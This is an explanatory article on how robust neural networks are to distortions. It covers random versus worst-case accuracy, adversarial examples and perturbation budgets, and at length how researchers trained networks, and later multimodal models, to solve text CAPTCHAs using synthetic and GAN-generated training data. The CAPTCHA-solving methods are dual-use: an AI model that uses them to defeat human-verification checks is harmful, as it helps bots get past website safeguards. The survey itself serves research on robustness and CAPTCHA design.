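# Robustness of neural networks to random input transformations, and the limits of training-based defences against adaptive attackers

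## What it means for a model to be robust to distortions

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that should not change the answer. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone tilts it, and a person can read a letter R whether it is straight, bent or crossed by a line. Computer programs were long bad at reading distorted letters, so in the late 1990s websites began showing visitors warped letters and admitting only those who could type them. Neural networks can now read such letters, largely because they have been trained on many randomly distorted examples. But a network that handles random distortions may still fail on a type of distortion absent from its training, on the most damaging distortion of a familiar type, or on inputs chosen to make it fail by someone who has studied it.

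### Classifiers and training

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a letter of the alphabet. A neural network computes a probability for each label and returns the most likely one. These probabilities depend on many numbers called weights, $w$, which training adjusts using labelled examples. Each example is a pair of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. The loss function $L(f(x), y)$ is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when that probability is low. In gradient descent, the training program calculates how the loss on a small batch of examples would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with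 the next batch, often many thousands of times.

Developers measure accuracy on examples they held back from training. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that this test assumes training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Attackers can violate this assumption by sending unusual inputs, or by finding a single input that causes a mistake and sending it repeatedly.

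### Three measures of robustness

A transformation family is a set of input changes $t(x; \theta)$, where $\theta$ determines which change applies and is drawn from a distribution $p(\theta)$. For example, in rotation by up to 30 degrees, $\theta$ is the angle, and $p(\theta)$ might make every angle between −30 and 30 degrees equally likely. To rotate an image, a program moves the pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, to $(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta)$, blends neighbouring pixels where the new position falls between grid points, and fills the empty corners with black. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied this family together with small horizontal and vertical shifts in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*.

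Someone who asks whether a network is "robust" to rotation may want to know how often it is right when chance picks the angle. The answer is its random accuracy:

$$A_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\;\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x;\theta)) = y\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over labelled images and over angles. Or the person may want to know for what share of images the network is right at every allowed angle. That is worst-case accuracy, with $\Theta$ for the set of allowed settings:

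$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x;\theta)) = y\}$$

An image's worst-case score drops from 1 to 0 if the network misclassifies it at even one angle. Suppose that only the 61 whole-number angles from −30 to 30 degrees can occur, and that a network misclassifies every image at exactly one of them. Its random accuracy is 60/61, or 98.4 per cent, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. If another network misclassifies one image in 61 at every angle and classifies the rest correctly at every angle, its random and worst-case accuracy are both 98.4 per cent. Random accuracy is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy but does not otherwise determine it. Engstrom and colleagues found a wide gap between the two in real image classifiers.

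Worst-case accuracy is also harder to measure than random accuracy. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws give a good estimate of random accuracy. Measuring worst-case accuracy requires a search for failures, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes an exact search as usually intractable. The paper gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a failure. Because a search can miss failures, the accuracy it gives is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

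Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a definition between average-case and worst-case robustness. They count a network as robust on an input if it errs on at most a small share $\rho$ of the allowed changes. With $\rho$ at 5 per cent, a network that misreads every image at only one of 61 angles would get a perfect score. That score is probably fair if the angle comes from a camera that tilts at random, but plainly not if an opponent is looking for the bad angle.

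An unseen distortion is one from outside the families used in training. Fog is unseen for a network trained only on rotated images, and so, strictly, is a rotation by 45 degrees if training stopped at 30. To measure accuracy on an unseen distortion, the tester uses the same formulas, replacing $t$ with the new distortion and again taking an average or a minimum. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test of this sort from 15 types of corruption, including frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, and told researchers not to train on them. A score on such a test holds only for the distortions it includes, and no test can include every distortion a network might meet.

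The literature often blurs these distinctions. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, found robustness "ill-defined", and Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that many papers write "robustness" when they mean only the adversarial kind. Recent work tends to classify robustness by the cause of the distortion. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on technical standards for the European Union's AI Act, separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, from natural robustness, and *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. This is useful for assigning responsibility, but it groups random rotations of the kind used in training with fog that was absent from training, although a network may handle the first well and the second badly.

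The formulas for random and worst-case accuracy each have a counterpart in training, which replaces the count of correct answers with the loss:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\,L(f(t(x;\theta)), y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\,L(f(t(x;\theta)), y)$$

The left-hand objective is data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly transformed copies of the examples with their labels unchanged. The right-hand objective is adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging version of each example that an attack can find.

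### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it but a person would not. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to work on spam filters in 2004 and credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to make them for neural networks. In this method, the attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel of an image, then adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. The altered image can look identical to the original but receive a different label. Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers a wider definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, including a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag.

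Without some limit the attacker could replace the cat with a dog and call the new label an error. The usual limit is a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed, which researchers measure with a norm, a formula for the size of a list of numbers. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, the two common choices are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

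An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change, which the attacker may spread thinly or concentrate in one place. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a change with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ size of 2.8. Turning a single black pixel white gives a change of size 1 in both norms. The faint overall change is therefore smaller than the single-pixel change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm but larger in the $\ell_2$ norm.

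The choice of norm matters because the budget is supposed to guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Goodfellow compared distances among handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images of that size. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the closest pair from different classes was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by 4.8 but left it recognisable as a 4. A noisy 4 can therefore be further from its original in $\ell_2$ distance than some 4s are from a 9. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair from different classes was 0.76 apart, so the noise was smaller than the distance between classes, as it should be.

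Neither norm suits rotation. When a white stroke on a black background rotates by a few degrees, pixels along its edge go from white to black, so the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change is close to the maximum even though a person hardly notices it. Engstrom and colleagues therefore limit rotations in degrees and shifts in pixels. Weather, lighting and camera defects raise the same difficulty, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues.

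Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned the value of results obtained with norms, because few real attackers have any reason to keep their changes small. People who stream a boxing match illegally, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen to escape automatic detection, and their viewers put up with it. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined exercise. They argue that a model which fails under such tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic ones. Success within a norm budget, however, is no evidence of safety outside it.

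### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Black-box attackers are weaker, but they can still try many rotations and keep one that fools the model. They can also build their own model and find inputs that fool it, since those inputs often fool other networks too.

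A static attacker chooses inputs without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. An attacker who has all the weights but runs an old attack with its default settings is not adaptive. Carlini and colleagues regard tests of that sort as nearly worthless, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences and may fail on a new one for incidental reasons. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about its design except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. Under this principle, a defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, but not its method of drawing them.

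The order of moves matters because whoever moves second can study what the other side has fixed. Suppose the attacker goes first. Any procedure that ignores the defender's model, Gilmer and colleagues observe, amounts in the end to a distribution over inputs, and the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can search the finished network for its errors, and the resulting inputs follow no fixed distribution, since they change whenever the network does. Let $p$ stand for any rule for choosing settings, which may differ from image to image. Then

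$$\max_p\,\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\,L(f(t(x;\theta)), y)\;\le\;\min_w\,\max_p\;\mathbb{E}\,L(f(t(x;\theta)), y)$$

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker commits to $p$ and the defender then chooses weights; on the right side, the defender commits first. The inequality always holds, so the defender never does worse by going second. According to Goodfellow, the defender usually wins in practice if the attacker goes first, but the problem is "extremely difficult" if the order is reversed. Real contests may also run for many rounds, with each side responding to the other's last move.

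### Text CAPTCHAs

Goodfellow gives the text CAPTCHA as an example of a contest in which the side trying to fool the network goes first. A text CAPTCHA (short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is an image of distorted characters that a website visitor must type correctly. Baird and Luk, in *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, date the first one to 1997, when Andrei Broder and colleagues built it to stop programs from flooding the AltaVista search engine with web addresses. Other sites wanted to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts or voting in polls. In a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, voting programs written by students gave MIT 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

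That story comes from *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that gave the idea a theory. Nobody can prove that a program is unable to do what a human brain does, so the paper borrowed an approach from cryptography. Much encryption rests on the belief that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. A CAPTCHA would rest on an artificial intelligence problem that researchers agree is unsolved, so anyone who wrote a program to pass the test would have solved the problem. *CAPTCHA* called this a win-win, because either websites can tell people from programs or the field gains a useful new ability. Von Ahn and his colleagues knew that many researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. That is less of a problem for a CAPTCHA than for a cipher, because a CAPTCHA has to hold only for the short time a visitor takes to answer, and later programs don't affect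 tests already passed.

CAPTCHA designers usually warp and rotate the characters, clutter the background with arcs and other shapes, and run the letters together. Warping and rotation make a single character harder to recognise. Clutter and joined letters hinder segmentation, the step in which a program finds where one character ends and the next begins. Help Net Security's *How to create effective CAPTCHAs* describes the schemes of 15 popular websites, all of which combined both kinds of obstacle.

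The word "attacker" has two meanings. In security papers such as *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026), the attacker is whoever builds a program to read the characters. In research on adversarial examples, the attacker is whoever feeds a network inputs meant to make it fail, which with a CAPTCHA is the website's side. Below, "attacker" always has the second meaning. For CAPTCHAs, we call the side that makes the test the designer and the program that answers it the solver.

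In the 2003 paper's formal version, the designer draws an image $x$ with label $y$ from one distribution and a transformation from another, and a program solves the problem to degree $\delta$ if it returns $y$ with probability at least $\delta$. This probability is the program's random accuracy. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues wrote in *reCAPTCHA* (2008) that a success rate of even 5 per cent counts as breaking a CAPTCHA, since programs can try repeatedly. Under the 2003 rules, the designer must also publish the generating program and keep only its random draws secret. Anyone can then use that program to produce as many correctly labelled distorted images as a learning algorithm needs.

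## How a text CAPTCHA solver is trained on the distortions it must read

A CAPTCHA program can generate unlimited labelled examples for training a solver because it picks the characters before it distorts them. Researchers who could not obtain a website's program wrote imitations of it, and much of the work described below went into making those imitations good enough to train on.

### The training pipeline

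Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, write the first half of the pipeline as a random process. If $y$ now stands for the whole string of characters and $\theta$ for the settings of the distortion, then

$$y\sim p(y),\qquad \theta\sim p(\theta),\qquad x\sim R(y,\theta)$$

The program randomly picks a length, a character for each position and a value for each setting, all from ranges the programmer has fixed. The renderer $R$ then draws the string in some font, distorts it and returns the image $x$. In *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018) imitated the CAPTCHA of Baidu, a Chinese search engine, using capital letters, rotations between −30 and 30 degrees, and straight or curved lines across the text.

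The researchers then train the network in the ordinary way. Given an image $x$, the network assigns a probability to each possible string. Its loss is $-\log q_w(y\mid x)$, where $q_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct string $y$. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training images. The researchers then generate new images with the same program and count how many the network reads without a mistake.

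These test images come from the same distribution as the training images, as ordinary accuracy tests assume. Nearly every test image is new, because six capital letters can form about 309 million strings and the program can distort each of them in countless ways. But the network does not need to have seen the same string before. It has trained on thousands of examples of each letter, tilted and bent by amounts from across the allowed range, and a new image mostly combines shapes close to those. If the program makes a new image for every training step, no image needs to be used twice, as Le and colleagues note, and the network cannot do well in training merely by memorising its examples.

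Ye and colleagues tested this training on one distortion at a time, using 200,000 generated images to train a network and 2,000 others to test it. The network read every test image in which the characters leaned by 15 or 30 degrees, and 99.55 per cent at 60 degrees. It read 98.85 per cent of images with wavy text and 92.9 per cent of those with warped characters. Accuracy was much lower when neighbouring characters overlapped. In images 150 pixels wide, it was 65 per cent with an overlap of 4 pixels and 25 per cent with an overlap of 10.

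### Finding the letters and naming them

Overlap causes trouble because it interferes with segmentation, the task of finding each character. Recognition, the task of naming a character once it has been found, is much easier for a neural network. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard (2004) measured the two tasks separately on six CAPTCHAs (also called human interaction proofs) from commercial websites.

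They did not have the programs that generated the websites' CAPTCHAs, so they used 2,500 real, hand-labelled images per experiment. For each type of CAPTCHA, they wrote a custom program to find the characters. It typically turned the image black and white, removed thin lines and kept connected regions about the size of a letter. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, then identified the character in each region.

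| CAPTCHA | Segmentation correct | Characters recognised, given correct segmentation | Average length | Whole CAPTCHA solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, version 2 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, version 1 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

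The recognition rates, from 82 to 96 per cent, are for single characters, and they count only characters that the custom program had located correctly. If $s$ is the segmentation rate and the network names each of $n$ characters correctly with probability $r$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{whole CAPTCHA solved}) = s\,r^n$$

Chellapilla and Simard calculated the last column this way. Even with perfect segmentation, a network that identifies 95 per cent of characters correctly would read only $0.95^8$, or about 66 per cent, of eight-character strings. To read 95 per cent of the strings, it would have to identify 99.4 per cent of characters correctly. In practice, errors probably cluster in the worst-distorted images, which would make the share of whole strings solved somewhat higher than the formula predicts.

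Because programs can try repeatedly, even the lowest of these success rates was enough to defeat the CAPTCHA. Chellapilla and Simard wanted programs to succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, but their solver succeeded at nearly 500 times that rate on the two hardest CAPTCHAs.

Most of the failures came from segmentation, although it had taken most of the programming effort. A program that isn't given the locations of the characters must try many positions. Most of these contain fragments, such as half a letter or two crossing lines, which are too varied for any training set to cover. The program must also choose the right combination of candidates. If only 8 of 20 plausible candidates are real characters, there are 125,970 possible combinations. Chellapilla and Simard, who worked at Microsoft, therefore designed a CAPTCHA with extra arcs that could be mistaken for parts of letters, and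 the company used a similar one for Hotmail registrations. Resistance to segmentation became a standard aim of CAPTCHA design.

### Networks that read the whole string

Later solvers did away with the separate segmentation step. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a network at Google that takes in a whole image and returns a whole string. One output layer gives a probability for each possible length $n$, and a further output layer for each position gives a probability for each character $y_i$:

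$$P(y\mid x)=P(n\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x)$$

The paper illustrates this with a photograph of house number 175 in which the edge of a door looks a little like a fourth digit. Suppose the network gives length three a probability of 0.9, length four a probability of 0.09, and each of the digits 1, 7 and 5 a probability of 0.9. The answer 175 then has a probability of $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. If the network gives a probability of 0.2 to the door edge being a 1, the answer 1751 has a probability of $0.09\times0.9^3\times0.2$, or about 0.013. Uncertainty about segmentation is therefore treated as uncertainty about length, and the training labels don't need to mark where the characters are. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the early layers learn to locate and separate the characters. In support, they found that deep networks did much better than shallow ones, even shallow ones with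 more weights.

The Google team trained a similar network on millions of words from the hardest category of reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, and tested it on 100,000 others. It transcribed 99.8 per cent correctly. For eight-letter words, that would mean about one wrong letter in 4,000. The team concluded that distorted text on its own had become much less useful for telling people from programs, though by then reCAPTCHA also relied on other evidence about its visitors. According to Le and colleagues, the team had access to reCAPTCHA's own generating program because it worked at Google. If so, the training and test distributions were the same, and the result shows what training can achieve under ideal conditions.

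In experiments on reading house numbers, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the training images at random by a few pixels. This raised accuracy by about half a percentage point on a public collection of about 200,000 street numbers. They found the shifts unnecessary when they trained on tens of millions of Google's own images.

### Imitating a generator from a few real images

An outsider has neither the website's program nor millions of labelled images. Ye and colleagues needed only 500 real images per CAPTCHA scheme because they used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is fake. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate fakes from real images, and the generator to make them harder to separate.

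They first used a search program to choose settings for an ordinary CAPTCHA generator, and a generator network to retouch its images until the discriminator detected fewer than 5 per cent of the fakes. Next, they trained a second pair of networks to clean up images by removing lines and background and widening the gaps between characters. They then trained a solver on 200,000 fakes, whose correct answers they knew. Finally, they fine-tuned the solver by continuing to train its later layers on the 500 real images.

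Ye and colleagues tested the solvers on 1,000 further real images from each of 11 CAPTCHAs then in use on popular websites. Solvers trained only on fake images read between 0 and 83 per cent of them, depending on the CAPTCHA, and fine-tuning raised the range to between 3 and 92 per cent. Google's CAPTCHA had the lowest rate both times, which the researchers attributed to the fonts in the fake images not looking enough like Google's.

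Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs*, made the fakes in a different way. One generator, $G$, turns a rough imitation $x$ into something that looks real, and a second, $F$, turns it back. Training penalises the difference between the original and the image that comes back:

$$\|F(G(x))-x\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all pixels. Without this penalty, $G$ could turn many different imitations into the same convincing image, whose letters would no longer match their labels. For each CAPTCHA, training the generators took 1,000 rough imitations and 1,000 real images, which did not have to show the same strings.

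The solver reads an image as a series of narrow slices, so it can handle strings of any length, whereas Ye and colleagues trained a separate solver for each length. Li and colleagues first trained their solver on between 20,000 and 300,000 fake images, then fine-tuned it on real images in batches of 100, chosen because they contained characters it had been misreading. Across ten websites, it read 22 to 88 per cent of real images after training on fakes alone, and 34 to 98 per cent after fine-tuning on 500 real ones.

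| Real images read correctly | Ye and colleagues: fakes only | With 500 real images | Li and colleagues: fakes only | With 500 real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7.0% | 78.0% | 26.6% | 87.5% |
| eBay | 52.0% | 86.6% | 74.3% | 92.1% |
| Sina | 40.6% | 52.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Weibo | 4.7% | 44.0% | 79.8% | 91.0% |

The first team collected its images in 2017–18 and the second in 2019. Websites may have changed their CAPTCHAs in between, so the later method's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Within each study, a few real images made a large difference. For Wikipedia, 100 real images raised the score of the second team's solver from 26.6 to 75.1 per cent. By 2019 some large sites, including Google and LinkedIn, had stopped using text CAPTCHAs.

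### Training as running the generator backwards

Le and colleagues offer an explanation of what a solver learns from synthetic images. The generating program goes from a string and settings to an image, and the solver has to go the other way. Bayes' rule gives the ideal answer:

$$p(y,\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y)\,p(\theta)\,p(x\mid y,\theta)$$

This is the probability that a particular string and particular settings produced the image. Calculating it directly would mean trying a huge number of strings and settings for every image. Suppose instead that a network outputs its own probabilities $q_w(y,\theta\mid x)$ and that training minimises the usual loss on images from the program. The average loss splits into two parts:

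$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_w(y,\theta\mid x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y,\theta\mid x)\,\big\|\,q_w(y,\theta\mid x)\big)+C$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Lowering the loss therefore moves the network's answers towards those of Bayes' rule. The heavy computation happens once, during training. The trained network of Le and colleagues took about a tenth of a second to read an image.

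The average in this formula runs over images from the generating program, so training gives no assurance about images from anywhere else. Le and colleagues wrote programs that imitated seven CAPTCHAs and trained a network on each. The networks correctly read between 91.0 and 99.9 per cent of new images from the same programs, but practically none of the 500 real images collected from each of Wikipedia and Facebook. The imitations looked right to a person, but small discrepancies made the networks fail, and even a one-pixel change in letter spacing lowered accuracy.

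To remedy this, Le and colleagues made the training images more varied than the real ones by adding elastic warping, which moves neighbouring parts of an image by smoothly varying amounts. Accuracy on real images rose to 81 per cent for Wikipedia and 42 per cent for Facebook. The Wikipedia figure is close to the 78 per cent that Ye and colleagues reached by fine-tuning on 500 real images. Synthetic training images can therefore work without matching the real ones exactly if their range of distortions is wide enough to include those in the real images, although the Facebook result shows that such a range can be hard to achieve.

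### General models and distorted text

Solvers of this kind are now largely obsolete, because nobody needs to train a network for each CAPTCHA. Multimodal models, which accept images and text together, can read plain distorted words when asked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *COGNITION* that models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could also solve many picture CAPTCHAs that depend mainly on recognition, but had more trouble with puzzles that required precise clicking or counting.

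The models read distorted text best when it consists of real words. In *CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each read about 95 per cent of distorted words correctly. On strings that mixed letters and digits, the best score was 67 per cent with a plain request, and 71 per cent when the researchers cropped the image and prompted the model to reread and describe it. Many of the errors came from confusing look-alikes such as 0 and O, or from giving the right letter in the wrong case, and people had trouble with these strings too. Familiar spelling probably also makes words easier, since a reader can guess a damaged letter in a word but not in a random string.

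Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-Bench*, found a wider gap. Given up to five attempts, GPT-4o, Seed1.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 92 to 96 per cent of distorted-word CAPTCHAs, but only 5 to 15 per cent of those the benchmark lists as "classic character". Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the distortions raised its score from 2.5 to 99.5 per cent on distorted words and from 3 to 33 per cent on classic characters.

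The models in these two text tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, assumes that such models can read ordinary distorted text and looks for text that they cannot read. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models transcribed none of 500 strings drawn as ASCII art, which forms large letters from typed symbols.

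## Where trained networks read distorted characters better than people

Neural networks can read single letters that are warped or crossed by lines better than people can, although people easily read the ASCII art that defeated the models in Chong's test. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave the same kinds of distorted characters to neural networks and to 44 people. The networks did at least as well as the people in all seven experiments, and far better under some heavy distortions.

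### The seven experiments

Each experiment increased one kind of distortion in four or five steps, from easy to nearly unreadable. The researchers used 31 capital letters and digits in Times Roman, leaving out I, O, Q, 0 and 1 because they are easily confused. A program drew each character, shifted it, changed its size by up to 20 per cent, rotated it by up to 20 degrees and added the distortion. Each experiment used 110,000 characters: 90,000 to train a convolutional network, 10,000 to check it during development and 10,000 to test it.

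Two of the experiments used elastic warping. If $x$ is the original image, the brightness of the warped image $x'$ at position $(u,v)$ is

$$x'(u,v)=x\big(u+d_1(u,v),\;v+d_2(u,v)\big)$$

The program starts with random numbers for the shifts $d_1$ and $d_2$, then smooths them. In global warp, it smooths them over a wide area, so neighbouring pixels move together and the whole letter bends and stretches. This defeats programs that compare a letter with stored templates. In local warp, it smooths them over a much smaller area, about the thickness of a stroke, so the letter's outline ripples. This defeats programs that look for details such as serifs. The researchers measured a warp's strength on a scale proportional to the average distance the ink moves.

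The other five experiments added random arcs to characters that already had a little of both warps. Foreground arcs have the same colour as the letters and, in a full CAPTCHA, join one letter to the next. Background arcs have the colour of the background and cut letters into pieces. Thin arcs were 2 pixels wide and thick ones 4 to 5, to resemble the thin and thick strokes of the Times font. In one experiment, the program kept thick foreground arcs from crossing the character. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, a font of size $S$ and an arc density $D$, the number of arcs was

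$$N=\left\lceil \frac{W H D}{S^2}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With an image of 90 by 50 pixels and a font size of 30, this gives 3 arcs at the lowest density, 0.5, and 13 at the highest, 2.5.

The 44 readers worked for a large software company and took the test on computers in their own offices. Each screen showed ten characters, each in its own box, chosen at random from 100 of the test characters for that setting. The readers typed their answers and moved on when ready, after 19 seconds on average.

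### Results

*Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005), a companion paper by the same four researchers, gives the networks' error rates for these distortions. The comparison paper shows people's exact scores only in graphs, so the last column of the table describes them in words.

| Distortion, with range of strength | Network's error, weakest and strongest setting | People |
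|---|---|---|
| Local warp, 20 to 80 | 0.01%, 3.51% | Very accurate up to 40, poor from 60 |
| Global warp, 120 to 300 | 0.04%, 4.81% | Slightly behind the network, above 85% throughout |
| Thin foreground arcs, 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.04%, 3.07% | Accurate up to 1.5, then a rapid fall |
| Thick foreground arcs, 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.27%, 34.04% | Accurate at 0.5, then a steeper fall than the network's |
| Thick foreground arcs that do not cross the character, 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.16%, 0.30% | Close to 100% throughout |
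| Thin background arcs, 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.00%, 0.06% | Almost the same as the network |
| Thick background arcs, 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.01%, 1.16% | Few errors up to 1.5, then a mild fall |

People and networks were both nearly perfect on the easy settings. The networks' lead was largest under strong local warp and dense thin arcs. At a local warp of 60, where people did poorly, the network identified about 99.5 per cent of characters, and at 80 more than 96 per cent. With thin arcs, it identified more than 95 per cent at every density.

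The researchers had deliberately used stronger distortion than any website would. On a real CAPTCHA, which has to stay easy for visitors, networks and people would usually have done equally well. But that is enough to make the distortion useless for telling programs from people, and Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that designers could no longer rely on character recognition for much of a CAPTCHA's strength.

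### What the network gained from training

The networks probably did better than people because they were trained on the exact distortion in the test, and because the images still held enough information to identify the character. With 90,000 training images and 31 characters, each network trained on about 2,900 labelled examples of every character under that distortion, while most people have read few letters with rippling edges. Training could therefore adjust the network's filters to the features that survive the distortion.

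The information left in the image sets a limit that no amount of training can raise. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the program started from character $y$, given that it produced image $x$. The best any reader can do is to name the most probable character each time, so

$$A_{\text{random}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_y\,p(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Suppose an arc covers the place where an E would have its bottom stroke. If E and F are then equally likely, any reader, human or machine, will be right about half the time on such images.

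At the strongest local warp, the network read more than 96 per cent of characters. The images therefore held enough information for at least that accuracy, and people's poor scores on them were not due to missing information. The same is true of thin arcs, which cover little of a letter.

Thick foreground arcs are different because they are as wide as the letter's own strokes and the same colour, so they fill gaps and hide edges. The network's error rose from 6 per cent at a density of 1.5 to 23 per cent at 2.0 and 34 per cent at 2.5. The companion paper attributes this to the loss of significant parts of the character. Its other results support that explanation, because the error never exceeded 0.36 per cent when the program kept equally thick arcs from crossing the character. A better network might have read more characters, so the 66 per cent accuracy at a density of 2.5 is only a rough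 lower bound on what is achievable.

### Later comparisons on whole CAPTCHAs

Google studied what makes the strings of characters in CAPTCHAs difficult for website visitors to read. For *Easy Does It*, Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues (2014) collected nearly a million CAPTCHA answers from 27,422 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The researchers began with six plain characters and changed one feature at a time.

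People could read letters that touched, but their accuracy dropped sharply as soon as letters overlapped. Up to three thin straight lines did no harm, but each further line lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points and slowed people by half a second. Up to 2,000 small dots also did no harm, but every additional 1,000 lowered accuracy by about 6 points and slowed people by 0.7 seconds. Rotation had little effect within 30 degrees of upright but could have a large effect beyond that. Font had the largest effect, with accuracy ranging from 97 per cent for Arial to 1 per cent for an ornate handwriting font.

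The study did not test any solver, but some of its results can be compared with those of Ye and colleagues, whose network read nearly all strings with characters tilted by 60 degrees. Large tilts thus seem harder for people than for a network trained on them, but overlap caused trouble for both.

People read plain digits with 98 per cent accuracy, so Bursztein and colleagues expected a similar score for a new CAPTCHA made of wavy, overlapping digits. People scored 89 per cent, because the waves and overlap together made 1 and 7 look alike. A font with a bar across the 7 raised the score to 97 per cent. After further changes, visitors to a Google page solved 95.3 per cent of about 20 million CAPTCHAs. People can therefore read distorted text very well when the designer has tested it on people, and a low human score on another CAPTCHA may partly reflect a few characters that look alike.

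*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared people with automated solvers on speed and accuracy. Its 1,400 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten types. Three of the types were distorted text: four unobscured characters, five partly masked characters, and moving characters. On these, people took 9 to 15 seconds on average and were 50 to 84 per cent accurate, depending on the type. The paper lists solver times of under a second and accuracy of 99.8 per cent.

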